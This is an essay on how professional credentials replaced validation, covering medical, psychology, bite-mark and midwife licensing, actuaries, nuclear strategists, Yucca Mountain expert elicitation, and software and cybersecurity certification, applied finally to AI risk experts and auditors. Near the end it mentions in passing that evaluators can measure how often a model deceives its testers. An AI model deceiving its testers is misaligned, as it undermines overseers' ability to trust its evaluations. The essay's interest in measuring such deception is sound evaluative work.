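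Illinois began licensing medical practitioners in 1877. People without a degree from a recognised medical school had to satisfy a new State Board of Health. A year later, the board estimated that the law had driven at least 1,400 of them out of the state (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*).

West Virginia followed in the early 1880s, after James Reeves, a Regular, campaigned for a licensing law. To practise, doctors needed either a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years' practice in the state, or a pass in an examination. A state board dominated by Regulars decided which colleges were reputable. It rejected the diploma of Frank Dent, an Eclectic who had practised for about six years, and a court fined him for continuing to practise.

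In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld West Virginia's medical licensing law, reasoning that few patients can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so "reliance must be placed upon the assurance given by his license". The Court did not require evidence that Regular doctors cured more patients than Eclectics did, and the Regulars would have struggled to provide it. They had vaccination and, increasingly, antiseptic surgery, but many of their everyday drugs were useless and some were poisonous.

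*Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation* calls Mohr's book the best single work on how American medical regulation began. In his account, one school of medicine won legal authority over the others before it had shown that its treatments were better. The quarrel led to a shooting in Wheeling in 1891 that left one doctor dead and another on trial for his life, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*. Mohr seems to accept that licensing now exists to protect patients. A reviewer in *Book Reviews* disagrees, and thinks Reeves's "guild mentality" is still strong in today's licensing boards.

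By 1900 most American states required doctors to have a licence, and doctors attended about half of the country's births. Anderson and colleagues cite several of the first checks on licensed doctors, studies from 1912 to 1923 in which mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. Doctors carried infections from other patients on their hands and clothes, and many used forceps when they didn't need to. Some of the difference may have arisen because families called doctors to the most difficult births.

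Later evidence is more favourable to licensing, but thin. A 2005 study by Law and Kim, which Anderson and colleagues also describe, found fewer maternal deaths where doctors faced stricter licensing rules. The study had maternal death figures for only two years, 1920 and 1930, so something else could easily explain the difference.

Medical licensing spread to every state. The treatments doctors study have changed almost completely since 1889, and many modern ones have passed controlled trials. People now have good reasons to trust a medical licence, but researchers supplied most of them long after the Court told patients to rely on it.

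### Clinical psychologists

Connecticut passed the first American law regulating psychologists in 1945, and every state had one by 1977. Candidates typically needed a doctorate and supervised practice, and had to pass an examination. They learned to assess people through long interviews and projective tests, in which a patient might describe what an inkblot looks like. Clinicians were confident that they could learn a great deal from these methods.

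After the Second World War, the Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers, needed far more psychologists and paid to train them. It also funded a study of how to choose the trainees, which E. Lowell Kelly and Donald Fiske published in 1951 as *The Prediction of Performance in Clinical Psychology*. Assessors used interviews, group exercises and projective tests such as inkblots to predict how well each candidate would do. Most of the predictions were weak. Assessors who saw only a candidate's file and objective test scores did about as well as those who also used interviews and projective tests.

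Kelly and Fiske had to measure success largely through supervisors' ratings, which contain errors. The study also tested psychologists' skill at judging people, not at treating them. The finding was still awkward for the profession, because its most characteristic methods added little when it used them to assess its own recruits.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would break parole or succeed in training. The formulas did at least as well in all but perhaps one. The later review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite reached much the same conclusion.

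Robyn Dawes, whose criticism Goldman mentions, turned from prediction to therapy in *House of Cards* (1994). He accepted that therapy helps. In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass had combined nearly 400 controlled evaluations and found that the typical client ended up better off than 75% of untreated people. But therapists' training and experience seemed to make little difference to the results. In an experiment Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley reported in 1979, distressed students improved as much, on average, with kindly college professors untrained in therapy as with experienced therapists. Dawes concluded that clients could learn very little from a licence about whether a therapist would help them.

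Later researchers have softened this conclusion without overturning it. Stein and Lambert (1995) found that better-trained therapists had modestly better results on some measures and had fewer clients drop out. Spengler and colleagues (2009) combined 75 studies of clinical judgement and found that more experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would be more accurate than one with less about 53% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists for several years and found that, on average, their patients' results got very slightly worse as the therapists gained experience.

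The untrained helpers in these experiments were often carefully chosen, and many of their clients had fairly mild problems. It would therefore be rash to conclude that a kindly professor could safely treat someone who is suicidal.

Every state still licenses psychologists. The research changed practice more than it changed licensing, and many clinicians now use therapies that have done well in controlled trials. Some therapists reliably get better results than others, but their past clients' progress is a better way to identify them than their licences.

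### Bite-mark analysts

Dentists can identify the victims of a plane crash by comparing their teeth with dental records. They often have the full set of teeth, and the passenger list is short. Identifying an attacker from a bite on someone's skin is much harder. A bite usually records only the front teeth, skin stretches and swells, and the biter could be almost anyone. According to *Forensic bitemark identification* (Saks, Albright and colleagues, 2016), forensic dentists therefore refused to try until 1974.

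Forensic dentists doubted that they could identify people from bite marks until the courts convinced them that they could, according to Saks and colleagues. They changed their minds because of a Californian murder case, *People v. Marx* (1975), in which three dentists testified that a bite on the victim's nose fitted the defendant's teeth. Those three thought the case was a rare exception, since the teeth were very unusual and the mark was the clearest they had ever seen. Later courts ignored this and cited *Marx* as if it showed that bite marks in general could identify people. In 1978 a Californian appeals court accepted the testimony of three forensic dentists as proof that their whole field accepted the method.

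The American Board of Forensic Odontology began certifying forensic dentists in 1976. According to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, the board requires training, more than two years' experience and an examination. Holders renew the certificate every five years through further education, without another examination. The listed requirements don't include a record of correct identifications.

The scientific case for identifying people by their bitemarks was weak from the start. In 1960 the British dentist Ron Fearnhead compared bites in cheese, apples and chocolate with models of people's teeth. A model from someone who had bitten none of the food fitted the marks as perfectly as the teeth that had made them. Fearnhead concluded that courts should never admit identifications from bruises in flesh. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a draft review for NIST, the US standards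 institute, describes the experiment.

A 1984 study seemed to support the dentists. It used 397 bite records to estimate that the lower teeth alone could be arranged in about six trillion ways, so a match of five teeth would be enough to identify someone. But the calculation assumed that each tooth's position was independent of the others. If five features each occur in one person in ten and are independent, one person in 100,000 has all five, but if they always occur together, one person in ten does. When researchers repeated the analysis in 2011, they found similar sets of teeth far more often than the original study had implied.

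Few researchers have tested whether dentists can pick the right biter when somebody knows the answer. Saks and colleagues describe four such tests.

| Year | What the dentists examined | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Bites in pigskin | 24% wrong in ideal conditions; 91% wrong from photographs taken a day later |
| 1999 | Three bites from real cases and one in cheese, each compared with seven sets of teeth | Nearly half of responses wrong |
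| 2001 | Bites in pigskin | Wrong person linked to the bite 15.9% of the time on average; real biter missed 25% of the time |
| 2007 | Bites in dental wax | Wrong person linked to the bite up to 15% of the time |

The first of these tests was published a year before the board was founded, so the board had a warning. The board ran the 1999 test, and the dentists in the 2001 test also held its certificate. Pigskin and wax hold a mark better than living human skin, so mistakes were probably more common in real cases than in the tests.

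The 1999 median error rate of 12.5% was worse than it might look, because the highest possible rate was 27%. A dentist who chose the wrong person from seven made only two mistakes, choosing that person and missing the right one, and got credit for the other five sets of teeth. With 100 sets of teeth to choose from, a dentist who blamed an innocent person every time would have been scored "98% correct".

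In *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, Freeman and Pretty (2015) tested something more basic: whether certified dentists could agree on what a bite mark is. They contacted 103 of the board's certified members, and 39 of them judged all 100 sets of injury photographs. Saks and colleagues, who count 38 examiners, say they averaged 20 years' experience with bite marks. The examiners agreed unanimously in only 4 of the 100 cases on whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion. In 71 cases, fewer than 70% agreed on whether the injury was a human bite mark, possibly one, or not one. Sauerwein and colleagues considered these questions together with a third, whether individual teeth were visible, and found that at least 90% of the examiners agreed in only 8% of cases.

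Freeman and Pretty had no correct answers to compare with these judgements, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy. But disagreement puts a limit on accuracy. If 60% of examiners call an injury a bite mark and 40% say it isn't, at least 40% of them are wrong. The dentists were also judging only whether an injury was a bite mark, which is easier than identifying who made it.

DNA testing made it possible to check bite-mark testimony in real cases. Morgan (2024), in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, counts at least 27 wrongful convictions associated with mistakes about bite marks. Robert Lee Stinson spent over 23 years in prison for a murder in Wisconsin. The only physical evidence at his trial was the testimony of two board-certified dentists, according to the Innocence Project's *Description of bite mark exonerations and statistical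 analysis* (2019). One of them had said there was "no margin for error". Morgan also notes that the four dentists who helped to convict the serial killer Ted Bundy in 1979 became leaders of the field and all later contributed to wrongful convictions.

After reviewing more than 400 sources, Sauerwein and colleagues found that the data did not support any of the three premises of bitemark analysis: that people's front teeth are unique, that skin records them accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks reliably. They concluded that the method can't be relied on even to rule a suspect out.

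Forensic dentists replied in AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, a joint statement by the board and two other groups. They accepted that skin is an uncertain record and that some past opinions were wrong, but said the mistaken identifications dated from the 1980s and 1990s and the field had long since stopped naming individual biters. Draft (2025) also reports that the board now prohibits its members from identifying a specific person. Members can still say that someone's teeth are "excluded" or "not excluded" as the source of a mark.

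This is an improvement, since a dentist can no longer tell a jury that only one person in the world could have made a bite. But dentists can still help convict an innocent person by wrongly reporting "not excluded", or free a guilty one by wrongly reporting "excluded". An earlier defence, published by eleven forensic dentists in 2018, also emphasised better standards. Zalman and Windell, in *The Bite Mark Dentists and the Counterattack on Forensic Science Reform*, complain that it did not answer the evidence that the method itself is unreliable.

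Despite all of this, the American Board of Forensic Odontology announced new certified members in 2025 and planned a bite-mark workshop for February 2026. Its service for lawyers seeking expert witnesses still lists bite-mark analysis. By mid-2024 no American court had ruled such evidence inadmissible, according to Morgan, although courts in Texas have followed a state commission's advice to keep it out.

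### Midwives

Licensing midwives seems to have saved lives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require midwives to be licensed. The requirements varied a lot. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California made them graduate from a recognised school of midwifery and pass an examination.

The case for midwife licensing laws was partly wrong. Doctors blamed midwives for puerperal fever, an infection after childbirth that caused about half of all maternal deaths, even though studies at the time suggested that trained midwives were safer than doctors. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, and others accepted licensing as a more practical alternative.

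Anderson and colleagues tested the laws by comparing changes in maternal deaths in states that introduced licensing with changes over the same years in states that didn't. They had 1,296 yearly figures from the states, and data from both before and after the law for 18 of those that introduced one. In simplified form, they estimated:

ln(maternal deaths per 100,000 births) = state effect + year effect + b × (licence required) + other factors

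The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as one always being poorer than another, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as a new drug. The number b measures how much the death rate changed when a state started to require a licence. In the simplest version, without the other factors, b was −0.076, a fall of about 7%. Adding those factors gave estimated falls of between 7% and 8%. From the average rate of 648 deaths per 100,000 births, a 7% fall means about 45 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

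The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger, because doctors delivered many of the babies. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, and only their patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that deaths from tetanus, or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, fell when states introduced licensing. Those deaths should have fallen if hygiene had been improving for other reasons at the same time. Nor had maternal deaths started to fall faster in these states before the laws took effect. The researchers still couldn't separate the benefit of teaching midwives from the benefit of keeping bad ones out. The evidence that licensing helped newborn babies is weaker, with a modest fall in deaths at most.

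Even the mildest laws, which required midwives to have only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, were associated with about 5% fewer maternal deaths. The estimated reduction was larger in states that required graduation, but the difference could be due to chance. A short course on the few things that matter most may therefore provide much of a credential's benefit.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. Pettersson-Lidbom (2015), in *Midwives and Maternal Mortality*, estimates that doubling the number of trained midwives in nineteenth-century Sweden cut maternal deaths by 20% to 40%. In England, trained midwives delivered a growing share of babies after a 1902 law, but Reid (2012), in *Mrs Killer and Dr Crook*, notes that national figures for maternal deaths and stillbirths did not improve as expected over the next three decades.

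American midwives were successful and their credential had the best evidence behind it, but they still lost what Abbott calls their jurisdiction. They attended about half of births in 1900 and only 9% by 1940, as families turned to doctors and hospitals. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence to counter the doctors' campaign against them.

The midwives' licence was as untested as the others when states introduced it, but some of the methods it required had been tested. Instructors taught midwives to keep their hands clean, avoid unnecessary intervention and call a doctor when a birth went wrong. Ignaz Semmelweis had shown in Vienna in the 1840s that handwashing prevented puerperal fever. The bite-mark board, by contrast, examined people in a method that had already failed a test.

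### How a certificate takes the place of a test

Bite-mark analysis shows most clearly how certification can replace validation. Once a certifying board exists, its members become the obvious people to ask whether the method works. In a 2023 appeal by a prisoner named Hill, even the dissenting opinion treated the board as the "relevant scientific community", according to Morgan. Many of the people who run the board analyse bite marks themselves, so to reject the method they would have to tell a court that part of their own work was worthless. People who had already reached that conclusion would be the least likely to apply for certification.

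Courts treat an expert's certificate and earlier rulings as evidence that the method works. When a case goes wrong, it is easier to blame the witness than the method. In *Ege v. Yukins* (2005), a federal court considered a dentist's claim that, of the 3.5 million people in the Detroit area, only the defendant could have left a mark on the victim's cheek. The court called the evidence unreliable, partly because of the dentist's poor reputation and partly because he had used a number. His main fault was following the normal practice of his field, since other forensic dentists, as Saks and colleagues point out, routinely made the stronger claim of ruling out everyone else in the world.

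Even the Daubert test, under which judges consider error rates, made no difference to whether courts admitted bite-mark evidence. Accreditation, which the hospital ethicists' certificate also has, didn't help either. In their statement, the forensic dentists stress that an outside body has accredited their board until 2028 under an international standard for organisations that certify people. Such a standard can ensure that a board runs its examinations fairly, but not that the method it examines people in works.

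Finally, the profession can dismiss its critics as unqualified. The forensic dentists accused NIST's reviewers of "an apparent lack of expertise in Forensic Odontology" and said the reviewers should have consulted experts with a range of views on the main findings. Outsiders sometimes misunderstand a field, and the reviewers had admitted that none of them was a forensic dentist. But they had organised a two-day workshop for almost 50 people and deliberately invited forensic dentists who disagreed with one another. People without dental training can also see that 39 dentists gave different answers about the same photographs.

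Critics inside the field were attacked despite their expertise. Mary Bush, a former president of the American Society of Forensic Odontology, used a machine to make bites in the skin of human cadavers and found that no two bites from the same teeth looked alike. According to Morgan, Bush recalls that colleagues praised this work until defence lawyers began citing it in court, and that advocates of bite-mark analysis then "openly criticized, bullied" and verbally attacked her team.

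The process is not inevitable, and it was never complete in psychology. Kelly, Fiske, Meehl and Dawes were all psychologists, so it was hard to call them outsiders. They had university posts and didn't depend on selling clinical judgements. The American Psychological Association elected Meehl president eight years after he published the book that embarrassed many of its members. Their research did not change who gets a licence, but it was easy to publish and students still learn about it.

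Midwives never got to judge their own method, because doctors and health officials wrote the licensing rules and the government counted the deaths. This was hard on the midwives, but it let researchers later measure whether licensing worked without relying on the profession's opinion.

Two other forensic methods disappeared much faster than bite-mark analysis after bad reviews. The National Academy of Sciences criticised voiceprint identification in 1979, and its research council reported on the chemical matching of bullets in 2004. Saks and colleagues say that voiceprint identification declined after the FBI stopped offering experts to support prosecutions, and that the same happened to bullet matching. A large organisation that relies on a method can do a lot to end it, even if its practitioners object. Bite-mark analysts mostly worked case by case for local prosecutors, so no single employer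 had that influence.

The bite-mark board did more than defend itself. It sponsored the study in which its own members disagreed so badly, and it rewrote its standards in 2013, 2016 and 2018. But according to Saks and colleagues, its officials asked for the study's results to stay unpublished until they had done more research. In a later statement, the dentists complained that NIST had relied on an unpublished study that had not been peer reviewed. They dated that study to 2016, but they probably meant the one the board sponsored.

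### Are the failures typical?

Bite-mark analysis is well known because it helped send innocent people to prison. Few people write about certifications that worked, so well-known failures are weak evidence of how often certification fails. Forensic dentists reasonably ask how many of their opinions DNA later confirmed, but nobody knows that number or the total number of bite-mark cases.

Studies that weren't prompted by a scandal found less dramatic results. Anderson and colleagues describe a study that compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits from states with strict and lax licensing rules for dentists. The recruits' teeth were equally healthy, though there was some evidence that strict rules made basic dental work more expensive. Another study found no sign that requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision improved babies' birth weight or prevented injuries. These studies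 mostly compare stricter rules with looser ones, so they can't show what would happen with no licensing at all. They do suggest that credentials that neither help nor harm patients much may be more common than successes like the midwives' or disasters like bite-mark analysis.

In all four professions, somebody could also eventually check the outcomes. They could see whether mothers survived and whether clients recovered, and DNA identified the real attacker. Even so, the worst mistakes took decades to expose, and Stinson spent most of that time in prison. A board that certified people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 could repeat all of the bite-mark board's mistakes without ever getting a result that proved it wrong.

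## How did other fields cope with distant outcomes or decide not to certify?

The bite-mark board could have tested its members on bite marks whose source was known. Some professions have had no such test, because the outcomes they advised on were decades or thousands of years away, or were events everyone hoped would never happen. They had to find other ways to decide whom to trust. In computing, professional and scientific bodies considered licences and certificates and decided to wait.

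### Actuaries before Parliament

An actuary at a life-insurance company calculates how much the company must charge now and keep in reserve to pay claims over several decades. A company that charges too little can look prosperous for years, because most of its customers are still alive and paying premiums.

In 1853 a House of Commons committee investigated the insurance industry and asked how anyone could be sure that the companies' financial reports were accurate. One witness, Samuel Ingall, replied that the best security was character. The historian Theodore Porter describes in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) how British actuaries successfully resisted outside pressure to spell out the criteria behind their decisions.

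The actuaries had a reasonable case against a single formula, which would have suited some companies badly because their customers and investments differed. But the lack of a stated rule was also convenient for the actuaries, because outsiders could hardly ever show that one of them had acted improperly. Independent opinions were hard to find too. Hendriks, who reviewed some of the committee's recommendations in *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance*, was himself actuary to the Globe Insurance Company.

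Actuaries had a great advantage over people who estimate the risk of extinction, because their customers died at different times and the early deaths could be used to check their predictions. Suppose a company insures 10,000 people aged 40 and its tables predict that 1% of them will die within a year. It should expect about 100 deaths, and chance alone will rarely change that number by more than 20. If 160 people die, the tables are almost certainly wrong, and the actuary finds out decades before most of the policies fall due.

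This check was much less useful to small companies. One with 500 such customers would expect five deaths a year, but would see eight or more by chance about one year in eight. *Medical Statistics of Life Assurance Companies*, a Victorian article, notes that insurers had published almost no medical statistics of this kind apart from one Scottish fund's in 1847. Few companies were established enough to have useful data, and their records were poor.

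Better mortality data later made part of the actuaries' work checkable, but it couldn't show whether an actuary had guessed interest rates correctly for the next forty years, or whether the directors were honest. The earlier reliance on character had cost policyholders money. In 1870, after the Albert Life Assurance Company collapsed, Parliament made insurers publish their accounts and regular valuations by an actuary.

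### Strategists who had never fought a nuclear war

In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up, employed mathematicians, economists and social scientists to study nuclear war. Few of them had any experience of war. When Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961, he brought several young analysts into the Pentagon, where they were soon overruling senior officers.

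In the most famous story about nuclear strategists, one ends an argument by saying, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy* attributes the line to an unnamed 29-year-old aide. The American Conservative quotes the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi attributing a similar line to RAND's Herman Kahn: "How many thermonuclear wars have you fought recently?" It isn't clear who said it first, or whether the two stories have a common origin.

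The retort works against an officer who claims authority from experience, because experience of bombing Germany might not transfer to a nuclear war that could be over in an afternoon. But it doesn't support the analyst's own claim to authority. If nobody has fought a nuclear war, everyone is, as Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) put it, "equally lacking in experience". McNamara needed another reason to prefer the analysts, and much of that reason was their method.

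Alain Enthoven, an economist who had spent four years at RAND, compared weapons by calculating what each would cost and how well it would do a given job. Time's *The Whizziest Kid*, a profile from the early 1960s, reports that officers' recommendations often failed Enthoven's analysis, and that the analysts tended to translate military "experience" as "emotion". Enthoven wanted defence planners to ask "what's right, not who's right". Officers had to learn the language of systems analysis to win arguments, and Enthoven was soon running a four-week course for them.

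Some of the analysts' claims could be checked without a war. Cancelling the Skybolt missile saved $3 billion, or $2 billion after paying for its replacements, and an accountant could verify those figures. RAND's Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise attack could cripple American bombers because they were concentrated at a few bases, and anyone could count those bases on a map. Enthoven told WGBH that American strategy in the 1950s had assumed overwhelming Soviet superiority on land, which could be checked partly by counting divisions. The analysts were often better than the officers at this kind of work. But skill at costing missiles was poor evidence that they could predict how Soviet leaders would behave after the first bomb fell.

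RAND turned to simulation for questions of that sort. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two rival games that RAND staff built in the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game. Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians, called war-gaming "a substitute for experimentation", since nobody could bomb cities as a test. In the mathematicians' game, players managed 19 countries with simplified economies that traded five commodities. The rules fixed the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance. At the most destructive of three levels, the target lost 60% of its capital, 40% of its people and 30% of its forces.

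RAND's social scientists thought this was absurd. They built a game that relied on players' knowledge of each country's politics and history, and they tried to make the decisions feel real.

The mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both countries. No one used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game. Its players felt a "sense of crushing responsibility", one of the researchers recalled, and people who had demanded bold policies in print became very cautious.

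*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that realism restrained the players by engaging their emotions. That is plausible, but the games also had different rules, and each was run only a few times. The article also allows that the mathematicians' players may just have been testing the limits of a new game. An official who asked RAND in 1955 whether leaders would use nuclear weapons could have got opposite answers from two of its divisions, each supported by a simulation whose results may have reflected what its designers had built into it.

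The mathematicians' game produced no definitive findings, but their approach became the dominant way of discussing nuclear strategy. The social scientists' game spread to universities and the State Department. According to *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022), war-gaming as a profession still has no established path from novice to master and no reliable standard of expertise.

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence of the strategists' expertise. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND, called it a stunning achievement or else "stunning good fortune", and it is hard to tell which from the evidence. Suppose that in 1945 one strategist had put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The probability of eighty years without nuclear war would be about 0.45 if the first were right and 0.92 if the second were, so those eighty years would only double the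 odds in the second strategist's favour. They are much stronger evidence against the novelist C. P. Snow's 1960 claim that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically disarmed.

A strategist's published warnings may not have been forecasts. Wohlstetter became famous for describing a "delicate balance of terror", but the historian Ron Robin concludes that he never really believed a Soviet attack was probable. If Robin is right, scoring Wohlstetter on the danger his writings implied would have tested a belief he didn't hold.

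### Ten thousand years under a mountain

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a place to bury highly radioactive waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have to decide whether the site could contain the waste for thousands of years. No test could run that long, so both agencies expected to rely partly on experts' opinions.

*Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) set out how the Commission's staff wanted the department to obtain those opinions. Expert elicitation is a formal, documented procedure for getting judgements, usually from several people and often as probabilities. The staff suggested considering it where data were impractical to collect, where large uncertainties affected whether the site met the rules, where several models fitted the same data, or where someone had to judge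 whether an assumption was cautious enough.

The staff worried that the department would ask experts for opinions to avoid collecting evidence. Nevada shared this worry and complained that the guidance allowed cost as a reason for using experts. Its example was a steep, unexplained change in groundwater level north of the mountain. The project had considered this important when it had money for fieldwork, and apparently decided it wasn't when the money ran short. The staff replied that they would not accept opinions in place of data the department could reasonably get.

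The staff wanted experts who:

- had the necessary knowledge and expertise
- had shown that they could apply it
- represented a broad range of independent opinions and approaches
- would let the public know which judgements were theirs
- would publicly disclose any potential conflicts of interest

The department could judge a candidate's knowledge by their degrees, jobs, publications, awards, peer review work and positions in professional societies. It could judge their ability to apply that knowledge by their research and consulting on similar problems, and by their experience in earlier elicitations. Neither list includes a score for accuracy, so these two criteria are little better than those the UN used to choose its AI panel.

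The other three criteria are more useful, because an outsider can check them without knowing any geology. To get independent opinions, Kotra and colleagues recommended choosing experts who had trained at different institutions. This makes errors independent more directly than limiting how many members share a nationality. They recommended a balanced panel and full disclosure rather than excluding people with conflicts of interest, because the field was so small that excluding them would have removed much of the knowledge.

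Before giving any opinions, the experts practised expressing uncertainty as probabilities and learned about common biases. Specialists in probability helped break the main question into smaller ones, then interviewed each expert in private. They might ask, for example, how easily water passes through one layer of rock instead of whether the mountain would leak. Experts could revise their answers after seeing the results, but had to explain why.

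Nobody could measure the experts' accuracy, so the staff asked instead for a record of each expert's own judgements, the assumptions, calculations and literature behind them, and how any judgements had been combined. A unanimous summary without the individual opinions was generally not enough. The department had to revisit the results if new data appeared that could change the experts' minds.

Cooke's model would have given more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. Kotra and colleagues thought equal weights would often be most appropriate if the department had followed the steps properly.

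In 1992 and 1993, the Commission sponsored a trial in which experts predicted the future climate around Yucca Mountain. Colleagues nominated the candidates. The organisers sought a consensus, but the experts kept their own views, so the organisers combined the answers mathematically. The experts agreed that the training in probability and bias had been essential and said that visiting the mountain had made their interpretations more realistic, but the trial did not test whether their predictions were accurate.

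Kotra and colleagues warned that following their procedure scrupulously "in no way guarantees" adequate judgements. A careful record of a judgement doesn't make it correct, but it lets later scientists see exactly which assumption to challenge. Such a record would also have exposed the problem with Stuart Russell's borrowed probabilities before any lawyer did.

The method would probably work less well for AI. Geologists can drill into the rock and study how similar rock has behaved over millions of years, so experts assessing a waste site can use measurements to answer many of the smaller questions. Some parts of the question of an AI catastrophe can also be measured, such as how often a model deceives its testers, but others, such as how rival governments would respond, are nearly as hard to answer as the original question.

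### Why software engineers stayed unlicensed

In the late 1990s the engineering licensing board in Texas asked two computing societies to help it write an examination for software engineers. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), appointed a panel to consider the idea. The panel asked the board why it wanted licences, and the board said it wanted to assure public safety.

The panel then agreed that no test could identify people whose programs would never endanger the public, according to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM. An architect's signature on a building design means something because there are building codes and an agreed way to assess a structure, but software had neither. In May 1999 the ACM's governing council declared licensing "premature" and ineffective against the problems of software quality.

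A more practical flaw in the Texan scheme was that it covered consultants but not engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems. Candidates also had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, because the only legal route was the existing licence for professional engineers. Some council members suspected that the licensing bodies were trying to grab jurisdiction over software. Traditional engineering was attracting fewer people, and bodies that relied on licensing fees could see a growing market in software.

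A minority on the panel thought that licensing was coming anyway, so the ACM should help make it a good scheme. Some also hoped that a licence would push the field to mature. Both arguments have some force, and people make the same ones about certifying AI auditors today. The council decided that helping would lead the public to believe, wrongly, that engineers knew how to guarantee safety. In June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee working on the profession's standards, because the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. Communications of the ACM explains that the association objected to licensing, which it distinguished from certification.

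A national examination still opened in 2013. NCEES, which runs engineering licensing examinations in the United States, reported that the examination's first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total. Only 19 people registered for April 2018, and NCEES decided to end the examination after April 2019.

The examination's failure suggests that few employers or clients wanted the licence. It doesn't show that the ACM was right about safety, because so few people held the licence, most of them presumably by choice, that nobody could have measured whether making it compulsory would have prevented accidents.

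### The case against a cybersecurity profession

The US government was short of people to defend its computer networks, and some experts wanted formal credentials for the work. At the request of the Department of Homeland Security, a National Research Council committee studied the question. Its report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), advises against treating cybersecurity as a single profession, because the field was young, varied and changing quickly.

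The committee proposed two conditions that an occupation should meet before anyone tries to professionalise it:

- It has well-defined characteristics: stable knowledge and skills, stable roles and boundaries, clear career ladders, and agreed ethical standards. It need not have all of them, but the more the better.
- There is credible evidence that its workforce is deficient, for example in skill, legitimacy or accountability, and a compelling argument that the proposed measure would put each deficiency right.

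The committee also said the benefits should outweigh the drawbacks, and it divided this test into three questions. The first is whether the measure is worth the people it will keep out. The second is whether the extra information about candidates is worth the risk of false certainty about who is best. The third is whether a standard is worth having if it may be out of date by the time everyone agrees on it, or may discourage people from learning anything new.

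The National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* found a compelling and widely accepted case for professionalizing only one specialism, digital forensics. An examiner who recovers files for a trial does fairly narrow work, and law and procedure define most of it. The report suggests certifying these examiners and retesting them regularly, though some agencies that employed them didn't want outside certificates. A clear legal role isn't enough to justify certification, since bite-mark analysis also produced evidence for trials. Digital forensics differs because someone can plant known files on a disk and see whether an examiner finds them.

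Committee member Ronald Sanders was particularly worried about shortages. In Nextgov's *Cybersecurity Field Not Ready to Be Professionalized, Study Finds*, he said that professions create barriers to entry, which would probably be counterproductive when demand already exceeded supply. The committee also worried that self-taught hackers, who were among the best in the field, might not meet formal requirements.

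Franklin Reeder strongly disagreed. He had called for more rigorous credentials in a 2010 report written with a former federal chief information officer. In FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014), he argued that people could have said the same about medicine in the early twentieth century, and that waiting for the field to settle was dangerous. Tens of thousands of people claimed to be competent, and employers had trouble judging them.

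The comparison with medicine is weaker than it sounds, because doctors were licensed long before most of them had treatments that worked. Reeder's practical proposal was better. He complained that the early credentials tested knowledge and counted years of unmonitored experience, and he wanted new ones based on how well people did the job. The committee's objections about barriers would still apply, but employers could at least learn something about performance from such a certificate.

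In 2021 the British government helped set up the UK Cyber Security Council, which received a royal charter the following year. The council grants professional titles, including a chartered one, in separate specialisms such as security testing, but people can still work without a title. This follows two pieces of the American committee's advice, to treat specialisms separately and to encourage credentials rather than require them.

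### The same criteria applied to AI risk

The committee meant its criteria for a single occupation, but work on AI risk includes several. Most of the criteria give different results for testing whether a model can write attack code than for estimating the chance of human extinction.

The committee wanted a body of knowledge on which people "can be judged to a generally agreed-upon standard". Neither AI model evaluation nor extinction risk estimation has very stable knowledge. An examiner could test model evaluators on statistics and experimental design, which change slowly, but the techniques for evaluating AI models change quickly. People who estimate extinction risk have a worse problem, since they don't agree on what would count as a good answer.

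Roles and boundaries are unsettled too. The number of British firms that check AI systems depends heavily on the definition used. An estimate of extinction risk may come from a computer scientist, a philosopher or a professional forecaster, who don't recognise the boundaries of one another's jobs. Fellowships lead to research posts, which makes a career ladder of a sort, but people climb it through mentors and funders rather than an agreed set of grades.

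Ethical standards are the easiest to meet. People who disagree completely about extinction could still agree to disclose who pays them, say which figures are their own and correct their mistakes in public. A confidentiality rule would need careful drafting, because one meant to protect companies' secrets could silence employees who want to report a danger.

The British government cited research on flawed AI governance tools, which is only indirect evidence of deficiencies in the people who use them. There is almost certainly a deficiency among people who estimate the risk of extinction, because estimates of 0.38% and 3% can't both be right, but nobody can say whose it is. A certificate therefore couldn't remedy it without favouring one side. For auditors, however, an examiner could plant flaws in a test system and certify those who find them.

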